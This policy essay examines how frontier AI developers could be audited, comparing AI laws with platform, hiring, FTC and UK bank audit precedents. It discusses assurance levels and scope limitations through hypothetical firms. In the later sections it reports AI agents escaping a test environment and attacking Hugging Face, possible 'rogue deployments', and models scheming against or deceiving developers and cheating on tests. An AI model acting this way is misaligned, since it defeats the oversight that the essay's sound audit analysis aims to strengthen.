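If Larkspur kept the auditor away from its unreleased model, the last item would require the auditor to report the gap. But the auditor gives the report to Larkspur, and AB 1405 does not require Larkspur to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. Auditors must use widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor does not break the law just because none exist yet.

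### What Executive Order N-9-26 contemplates

Under Governor Newsom's order, the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the auditor registry, a month before the first Illinois audits could fall due. A Mondaq article gives both that date and 1 May, and also gives 2029 as the year registration becomes compulsory.

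TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists stronger measures that the order also asked experts to consider. One would require frontier companies to host an IVO inside their labs for regular audits. Another would require an IVO to confirm that an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", works. A third would require companies to have their frameworks and risk assessments verified against standards that an IVO deems adequate. This last proposal would give IVOs more control over the criteria than the federal bill does, because an IVO could approve the standard as well as apply it.

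In their November report, the experts assigned that job differently. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they recommended that the state itself set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also turn California's voluntary IVO designation into a licence the state could revoke, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

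None of this binds developers yet. Legislators would have to pass new bills, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them. The FRONTIER Act would block any California law that forced developers to accept verifiers. It would probably not block SB 813 or AB 1405, because their obligations fall on auditors.

### Regulatory markets

King traces the IVO model to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the objectives and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of meeting them. Hadfield was later one of the four experts who advised Newsom, and the panel recommended a similar division of work, in which the state sets standards and private verifiers check against them.

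King defends the design by arguing that technical criteria go out of date too quickly for Congress to write them into law. An IVO can change its methods as needed, and can pay for engineers and safety specialists whom a government department might struggle to attract. King also thinks the tiers are efficient, because judging a framework takes far more work than checking whether a company followed it.

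Other supporters have included Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Anthropic also wants outsiders to judge risk, but in a different form. According to the Assembly committee, the company proposed in June that independent evaluators publish reviews of a developer's risk report and state whether they disagree with the developer's overall assessment of each risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay that month, arguing that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would allow this only when the risk is imminent.

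A regulatory market needs the government to set an objective clear enough for private regulators to pursue. The FRONTIER Act's objective is so loose that an IVO would partly decide what it means by choosing a method. Two IVOs could agree on every measurement of Larkspur's model and still reach opposite verdicts because one gave more weight to the worst outcomes.

### Is acceptable risk a political question?

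Critics can therefore object that the bill hands a political decision to private firms. An engineer can measure how often Harrow's model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and perhaps estimate how much this raises the chance of an attack, but cannot measure whether faster drug discovery is worth the remaining risk. Harrow's shareholders and customers would enjoy many of the benefits, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model. People usually expect such a choice to be made by officials they can vote out, or whose bosses they can vote out.

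The bill's defenders could reply that Congress would already have made the choice by requiring the benefits to outweigh the risk. I find this reply weak because, as Larkspur's filter showed, that requirement settles little.

A better defence of IVO review is that, without it, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the developer has more to gain from a lenient limit than an IVO does. An IVO at least needs the government's approval for its methods and can lose its licence.

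The Under Secretary could also narrow the IVOs' discretion. The bill mandates minimum requirements for assessments, written through the ordinary federal process of public notice and comment. These could specify whose benefits every IVO must count and how heavily it must weigh the worst outcomes. The bill does not require them to do so, but Congress could address much of the objection by adding that requirement. King's problem of outdated criteria would not affect such a rule much, because the value a society places on avoiding mass deaths changes more slowly than the best test for a biological weapons risk.

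### Could verifiers drift towards lenient methods?

Even with a clear objective, IVOs might settle on undemanding tests. Rif Saurous of the evaluation non-profit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the work continues. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its own IVO, which could add to that pressure.

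Leniency could also spread without any pressure from clients. Suppose the first IVO to win a licence counts partial answers as refusals, as Larkspur's staff did. The safest approach for the next applicant is to copy the plan that the Under Secretary has already approved. Within a few years every IVO might do the same, and their agreement would look like a professional consensus.

King answers that IVOs would compete on their reputations and lose their licences for shoddy work. But he thinks developers would avoid IVOs known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and an IVO could use an easy test without being any of these.

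The threat of losing the licence is more persuasive, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure. Suppose an IVO wrongly passes ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is about a 60% chance that none of them causes one within five years, which would leave the IVO with a clean record. Lawsuits would add little, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

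The Under Secretary would not have to wait for a disaster, however. The bill allows extra assessments at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and it does not prevent the Under Secretary from using a different IVO. If the second IVO regraded Larkspur's 100 answers and counted six useful ones where the first had counted one, the lenient method would be obvious. This check works only if the second IVO has not copied the first one's plan. That is a good reason for Congress to fund CAISI, as King recommends, so that the government has its own testing methods.

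## Scopes set by regulators

A public authority can set an audit's scope through rules for a whole industry or through questions written for a single company. Officials have done both for years with online platforms, hiring software and banks. Those audits are evidence by analogy, since no frontier AI developer has yet undergone a mandatory audit.

### Auditing every duty of a large platform

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the platform complies with all its DSA obligations. These range from handling users' complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The audit also covers commitments the platform has made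 under voluntary codes of conduct. If the auditor cannot examine something, the auditor must explain why in the report.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the Act's list of what an audit report must contain, including the period covered, the main findings, the outsiders consulted and an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable.

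The DSA requires a compliance audit, but that audit covers some questions that would elsewhere need an adequacy review. Article 35 requires a platform's measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so an auditor checking compliance must judge whether the measures are good enough. If Illinois had imposed a similar duty on AI developers, Harrow's auditor would have to judge whether Harrow's measures were good enough, as well as confirm that Harrow had kept to its limit of 30 dangerous answers.

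However, no numerical threshold defines "effective". The European Commission's delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules made under the Act, does not supply benchmarks for each duty. The platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks, but it must then find better ones and defend them to a client that knows far more about the platform. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), commenting on the draft regulation, suggested that the Commission could specify how platforms must assess risks and which factors they must consider.

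Broad coverage also leaves open how deeply auditors must test. Under Article 38, a platform must offer users at least one way of receiving recommendations that does not rely on profiling them. An auditor might only confirm that the option exists in the settings menu, or might create test accounts, turn profiling off and see whether the recommendations still follow what each account has watched. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how auditors handled duties like this one in the first audit reports, published in late 2024, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. It proposes strengthening these audits with algorithmic auditing, which means testing how the software behaves.

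*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses how the sampling of content also affects an audit's depth. Suppose one post in 10,000 on a platform is illegal. An auditor who reads 1,000 random posts has about a 90% chance of finding none, even though a platform with a billion posts would have 100,000 illegal ones. The Commission can require an audit of illegal content, but whether the audit finds any depends largely on the sample.

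### A narrow audit of hiring tools

New York City chose a much smaller scope in Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the main calculation as an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one race or gender group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

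A precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. For tools that score candidates, the city's revised metric compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio between the groups is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which has a commercial interest in AI auditing, but their point is easy to verify.

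*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also do not specify whether the auditor must examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool that recommended equal numbers of men and women would pass an audit of the tool alone, even if the recruiter then ignored most of the women.

Some auditors go beyond the required calculation. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also cover governance and risk assessment. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits under the law and found further problems, including with the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups. They too have a stake in the subject, because they sell software for complying with the law.

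The law's coverage has been an even bigger problem than its metrics. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. A missing report does not prove a violation, since the employer may not use a covered tool, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

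The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists.

Frontier AI laws should suffer less from this problem. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which developers need an audit, and a firm with revenue of $2 billion cannot easily claim to fall below the $500 million threshold. But a similar problem could arise inside the audit whenever a framework depends on the developer's judgement, such as whether internal use of a model is "extensive" enough to require a test.

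### How Facebook came to choose its own criteria

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, writes orders for individual companies. Its 2011 settlements with Google and Facebook required each company to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years. FTC officials described these assessments as audits that would check whether the companies kept their privacy commitments.

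*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains why the assessments turned out much weaker. The orders required a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and an assessor who used generally accepted professional standards, but they did not specify a type of audit. Google and Facebook chose an attestation, in which the company's managers write assertions about it and select the criteria for testing them. The assessor then examines whether the assertions hold.

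Assessors of Google checked seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. They had to find some evidence for each. Gray found no sign, at least in the redacted versions of the assessments, that assessors had mapped where users' data went or compared the company's conduct with its public promises about privacy.

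Accountants had a detailed set of privacy principles, but their professional body only recommended using it, so a company could use its own checklist instead and still comply with the FTC's order. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The FTC's experience suggests that this requirement will do little to improve the audit criteria, because an auditor can follow accepted procedures while testing whether a company kept a very undemanding promise.

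Facebook's assessor was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its first assessment, delivered in 2013, PwC warned about Facebook's arrangements with phone makers, some of which could retrieve users' personal data. Facebook required the phone makers to certify that they followed its rules, but gave PwC little evidence that it checked their claims.

According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook responded by replacing the control that PwC had criticised with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data use policy. PwC found no exceptions to the new control in the next two assessments. Larkspur could similarly replace "we will test every model for cyberattacks" with "every engineer will sign our cybersecurity policy".

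The scope of the assessments was also a problem. In the version that the FTC released in 2018, PwC (2018) organised its tests around Facebook's own assertions and control activities. The assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, and Renda reports in Courthouse News that it found Facebook's efforts to protect user data adequate. During that period, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica allegedly obtained data on Facebook users and their friends from the developer of a personality quiz.

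The FTC did have some power to object to narrow assessments. Gray describes a 2017 case in which it accused Upromise, which had violated an earlier privacy order, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The FTC then required an evaluation by a specialist in website design, because the violation concerned disclosures that users might not notice or understand. A regulator can therefore tailor an audit to a known failure, but the FTC did so here only after Upromise had submitted the narrow assessments.

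### What the FTC changed

David Vladeck, who had promoted the first orders as an FTC official, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now. The agency was able to write new terms for Facebook in July 2019, when the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a second order. The table compares the assessments under the first order with the terms of the second (FTC, 2019).

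| | Facebook's assessments under the first order | Terms of the second order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls and criteria chosen by management | Every part of the privacy programme set out in the order, and how well each part works |
| Evidence | Written policies often sufficed | Findings may not rest primarily on management's assertions, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
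| Weaknesses | Exceptions to the chosen controls | Any gaps or weaknesses in the programme |
| Changed safeguards | Facebook could substitute an easier control | The assessor must evaluate the new safeguard for the time it was in effect and explain the basis for it separately |

The order also bars the assessor from withholding documents from the FTC on the grounds that they are confidential or contain trade secrets. Illinois, by contrast, lets the developer redact the audit report before the state sees it.

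Facebook still has some influence over what the assessor examines, because it designs its safeguards around risks it identifies itself. But the assessor must report any gap, and so has a reason to look for risks that Facebook missed. The phone makers would probably have remained in the report under this rule, whatever Facebook's managers did to the relevant control.

According to the FTC, a federal judge entered the order in April 2020. Another firm, Protiviti, carried out the first assessment under it, covering the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*, reports that Protiviti did not rely on management's assertions and used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its 230-page assessment, Protiviti concluded that the programme had a sound foundation but needed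 "substantial additional work".

It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the order. Protiviti was a new assessor examining a new programme, and it was likely to find some gaps after six months. PwC had also become more critical before the new terms took effect. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes a 2019 assessment in which PwC found that Facebook lacked an appropriate process for dealing with privacy incidents. By then the FTC and much of the press were investigating Facebook. Still, the new terms required the assessor to look for weaknesses, which PwC had largely been able to avoid in the earlier assessments by testing the controls it was given.

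The public learned less than the FTC did because Facebook and the agency redacted the specific weaknesses from Protiviti's summary before releasing it. They did so partly because a 2019 Supreme Court ruling had made it easier for companies to keep business information confidential. An audit with a good scope can therefore inform the regulator without letting anyone else judge whether the regulator acts on the findings.

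The FTC made similar changes elsewhere. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020) describes orders under which the agency approves each assessor, reconsiders that approval every two years and receives the evidence behind each assessor's conclusions. The orders also list specific safeguards. The FTC had a strong reason to be specific, because in 2018 a federal appeals court struck down its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, for requiring "reasonable" data security without defining it. According to *New and improved*, an article on the case from the University of North Carolina's law journals, the court thought such an order would leave the FTC managing LabMD's business. A regulator that ordered Harrow to have "reasonable" limits on dangerous answers might face the same objection.

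### When the regulator asks the question

British financial regulators can make an audit much more specific. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a report on a bank from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm, on any matter about which they could demand information. The regulator defines the questions. It can approve a reviewer the bank hires or appoint one directly, and the bank pays either way.

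In AI, a regulator that heard about Larkspur's unreleased model could ask who had used it since January, which tests Larkspur had skipped and who had decided to skip them. Larkspur's framework would not limit these questions, and the reviewer would not have to examine parts of the company that gave no cause for concern.

In the best-known review, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) appointed the consulting firm Promontory in 2014 to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory delivered its report in 2016, but the full text became public only in February 2018, when a parliamentary committee published it. Later that year the FCA concluded that it could not discipline the managers responsible, largely because its rules did not cover most commercial lending. The FCA had commissioned a review of conduct that it mostly lacked the power to punish,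 but the report still gave Parliament evidence of widespread mistreatment and of a gap in the law.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a similar power under the Online Safety Act. Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits explains that Ofcom can use a skilled person's report to investigate a possible breach or to understand a service's risks. The reports also restrain Ofcom, which must obtain one before it can order a messaging service to scan for child abuse images, a controversial measure because it could weaken private communication.

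### What the EU can ask of AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model above the EU's computing threshold. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

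This power lets the Commission decide what to examine, but it does not establish regular audits. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, though it does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. In its safety chapter, signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. A provider can do without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

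CCIA's claim that providers may simply choose internal assessment is misleading, because external evaluation is the default for signatories. The exceptions could be generous, however. A provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer evaluators unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and report that it had tried. The AI Office would have to notice that the search was not serious.

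The Code's list of risks is slightly broader than the American laws' list, because signatories must also always consider harmful manipulation. This could include cases where a model changes many people's beliefs or behaviour without causing a single deadly incident.

But the external evaluators examine models, while an Illinois auditor examines a company's compliance. An evaluator under the Code could rerun Larkspur's 100 biological requests and find the six useful answers, but might not learn that Larkspur's head of safety had objected to the release and been overruled. An audit of internal controls should uncover that. The EU therefore has stronger rules on testing models than on auditing the organisations that build them.

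### Should a regulator set the scope?

A regulator's main advantage is that it can widen the scope after something goes wrong, whether or not the company agrees. The FTC's second order added WhatsApp to an arrangement that had begun with Facebook. An ordinary auditor would have needed the client's consent to do that, and Facebook had shown with the phone makers that it preferred a narrower scope. A regulator also answers to elected politicians and the courts, so people who think it asks the wrong questions can complain to them.

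Regulators are slow, however. PwC raised its concern about the phone makers in 2013, and the stricter order did not take effect until 2020. A seven-year delay might be tolerable for a privacy programme that changes gradually, but AI developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time. Regulators can at least write general rules in advance, which is one reason for the FRONTIER Act's yearly review of minimum requirements. A power like section 166 could be faster still if officials used it within days of an incident and asked for a short report on one question.

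Limited expertise is harder to fix. Gray notes that the FTC has a small budget and limited means to hire technical consultants. A regulator can pay a specialist to answer a question, or make the company pay, but someone at the agency has to know what to ask. Officials who ask only whether Larkspur ran its biological test will learn that it did. To learn about the six useful answers, they have to ask how Larkspur's staff graded partial answers. New York's experience shows that an agency without the staff or inclination to look for violations can fail to enforce even a simple audit requirement.

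Political pressure could make the scope too narrow or too broad. A government that wanted its companies to release models quickly could ask narrow questions or none, while a government with a grudge against a developer could order repeated, sprawling reviews. Public accountability offers only partial protection, because voters may not notice when officials leave a question out.

The problems with letting a regulator set the scope are much less serious if the law sets a minimum that the regulator can add to but not reduce. The basic audit would then stay intact even if the regulator was busy, underfunded or friendly with the industry. Requiring the regulator to publish the questions it adds, with a short delay when needed for security, would make a vendetta against a developer easier to spot. The regulator would still need some technical staff, but far fewer than if it had to design every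 audit from scratch.

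## The auditor's power to widen an audit

A regulator usually hears about a problem from outside the company, but an auditor may come across one while looking for something else. Suppose Larkspur's auditor is checking the biological test for the March release and finds an engineer's note about a stronger model that nobody has mentioned. If the audit covers only the released model, the auditor can't investigate the stronger one.

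Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should be free to follow up important issues, which may become apparent only partway through an audit. They argue that a narrow scope lets a company technically meet its commitments while critical risks go unexamined. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers more discretion. They may bring in outside assessors where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

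The Illinois auditor has some of this freedom, and could ask about the unreleased model because a framework must cover internal use. But an auditor who investigated whether Larkspur's chatbot is addictive would be adding a criterion that neither the legislature nor Larkspur had adopted. Letting auditors examine more of a developer's activities is much easier to defend than letting them invent new duties.

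### Why one model is too small a subject

The abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about can arise in four ways, even when the auditor's finding about one part of the company is accurate:

- The auditor may examine the best-behaved model in a company that runs dozens.
- The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the result no longer describes the product.
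- Safe parts may combine into something unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help if software splits the job into many innocent-looking steps.
- The public product may be secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without any filters.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records might reveal a large training run that nobody had disclosed. Governance evidence helps the auditor decide how much to trust the other evidence, since a test report is less reliable if its author was under pressure to finish before a launch.

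A recent incident supports the wider view. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research points out that testing the final model before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo hopes to be hired for the deeper evaluation it recommends.

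### What each assurance level can support

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues link what an auditor examines to what it may conclude.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust | What it might conclude about Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, typically for a few weeks, through a programming interface and with limited internal information | Most of what the company states | Tests of the released model found no sign of dangerous biological help |
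| AAL-2 | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months, with interviews, decision records and samples of logs | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Larkspur ran the promised test before release, and the auditor got the same result |
| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Larkspur has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
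| AAL-4 | The same, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers had not imagined | Larkspur kept its commitments, even allowing for deliberate deception |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably never learn about Larkspur's unreleased model. At AAL-2, an engineer might mention it in an interview, but the auditor could still miss it if Larkspur wanted to hide it. AAL-3 is the first level at which all the company's activities are presumed to be in scope.

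Brundage and colleagues want every auditor to be able to adjust the scope, but they reserve the authority to examine anything for a level they considered infeasible in January 2026. Until that level is feasible, an auditor can follow a lead only as far as the company's disclosures and the available time allow. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

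### A scope written by the evaluator

In October 2026, METR published its own plan for what it calls alignment assessments, which examine whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR starts with what could go wrong rather than with what the developer promised, as a compliance audit does, so Harrow could not shorten METR's list of questions by promising less.

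METR wants to run its own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the company's simulation tools and the code used to train the models. An evaluator with only the finished model can observe that it cheats on tests, but one who also has the training code can change part of the training and see whether the cheating stops.

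METR would also investigate incidents inside the company by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

An earlier voluntary assessment shows the sort of conclusion METR can reach this way, on a question that a compliance audit might never have covered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's authorisation, but could not make them highly robust.

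METR writes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that broad analysis and deep access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its previous projects needed. It also considers periodic company-wide assessments much more promising, at least for misalignment, than checking one model at release. However, METR still needs each company's consent, and in November OpenAI agreed to let it set its own priorities only within one selected training run.

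Apollo proposed a different starting point in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its evaluators would work inside the company and try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. If developers could choose which claims to make, this would have the same weakness as an audit against the developer's framework. But in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that every developer must be able to make:

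1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Harrow could not drop the third claim just because its records looked bad. METR's plan is better for finding dangers that nobody has thought to make a claim about, while Apollo's would make it easier to compare developers.

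### What financial auditors do when a company refuses

A right to widen the audit is of little use if the company can refuse to provide records without consequence. Financial auditors call such a refusal a scope limitation and have detailed rules for it.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2016), a British auditing standard, requires auditors to modify their opinion if they cannot get enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are free from material misstatement. New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, lists three types of modified opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

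The choice depends partly on whether the problem is "pervasive". IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines effects as pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, they extend beyond specific items, could represent a substantial part of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts. An auditor who could not count the stock in one small warehouse would probably qualify the opinion, but would probably disclaim an opinion if a fire had destroyed most of the company's records.

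The international standard behind these national versions also covers refusals by managers. The auditor first asks them to remove the restriction, then raises it with the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If the possible effects of the missing evidence are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If a qualification would not convey how serious they are, the auditor withdraws where this is practical and lawful, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. A related standard bars auditors from accepting an audit if managers impose a limit that would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit.

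### Larkspur refuses its internal records

Suppose Larkspur's auditor follows up the engineer's note by asking about the unreleased model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend that developers disclose these four kinds of information about models they use internally. Larkspur refuses to provide any of this information, claiming that the records would expose its research plans.

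The auditor complains to Larkspur's board without success and then interviews engineers. The engineers confirm that the model exists and that colleagues use it, but they don't know how many do or whether anyone tested it before they started using it. The auditor has good evidence that Larkspur tested its public model before the March release.

The auditor can report that Larkspur kept its promise to test the public model. Larkspur's framework also requires tests before wide internal use, but the records that would show whether it ran them properly are missing, so the auditor cannot say whether Larkspur complied with the whole framework. The auditor should also avoid writing that it "found no evidence" of untested internal use. This would be true, but many readers would assume that the auditor had been able to look.

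The type of opinion the auditor should give depends on how much the gap affects the overall conclusion. If only two engineers had tried the model for an afternoon, a qualified opinion would be enough. It would say that Larkspur substantially complied, except that the auditor could not examine how the company used the model internally. But this is Larkspur's strongest model, and its engineers have relied on it since January. A disclaimer is more appropriate because readers need to know about that use to judge whether Larkspur manages catastrophic risk.

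A disclaimer would not let Larkspur hide a breach the auditor had already found. Under the financial standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any other problem that would have required a modified opinion. If the auditor knew that Larkspur had skipped the biological test after its June update, the report would include that too.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every report list what the audit excluded and why, including any denial of access. The auditor's report on Larkspur should name the records Larkspur withheld, give its explanation, and list the promises the auditor could not check. In Illinois, it is unclear what happens if an auditor cannot tell whether a developer "substantially complied". The auditor can probably decline to give an opinion, because the Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards. If the auditor withdrew, Larkspur would have to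 find another one or miss its yearly audit.

Some voluntary reviews already disclose their limits clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so readers can tell that it tests Anthropic's reasoning more than the facts behind it. They also disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

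Still, disclosure does not remove the incentive to refuse. If Larkspur's records prove a violation, it may prefer a disclaimer to a finding that the Attorney General could use in court. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the financial standards as precedent. But under those standards, the auditor mostly withholds an opinion, which is milder than an adverse inference. A disclaimer hurts a listed company because investors and securities regulators expect a clean opinion, and AI developers face no comparable pressure yet. Lawmakers could make an unjustified refusal itself a violation, so that the auditor would not have to guess what the records contain.

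### The case against open-ended audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. Firms large enough to need an audit can afford these amounts, but an audit with no limit would be hard to budget for and would take up the time of the safety staff who answer the auditor's questions.

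Auditors are shorter of staff than of money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes an objection from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs when Anthropic gave six METR researchers that access in October: "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

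Widening an audit without adding staff can make it shallower. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

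Discretion also makes audits harder to compare. Suppose Larkspur's auditor examines the security of its model weights and finds a serious weakness, while Harrow's auditor never checks. Harrow's report will look better even if its security is worse. Comparisons of one firm's audits over time can mislead in the same way, because an auditor may report fewer problems only because it looked somewhere else. METR partly avoided this by putting four companies through a similar process, but under the Illinois law each developer hires its own auditor.

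Developers also have good reason to worry about secrets. An auditor who can open any file might see the design of an unreleased model, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the premises or on monitored company devices, and dividing sensitive material among the audit team. These precautions make wide access safer but slow the work.

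Auditors may also use their freedom to examine whatever interests them most. Many of the people qualified to audit AI developers are researchers, and evidence that a model deceives its developers makes a better research paper than an out-of-date list of who has access to the laboratory. An auditor who specialised in deception might spend months on it and barely look at biological weapons, so the audit could leave out most of what the law requires even if the research was excellent.

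### A fixed core and a reserve of time

Brundage and colleagues would combine predefined criteria and a standard process with freedom for auditors over methods and scope. They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing the results, as scientists often do. This would stop an auditor from quietly changing a test after a disappointing result and let readers distinguish planned checks from later discoveries.

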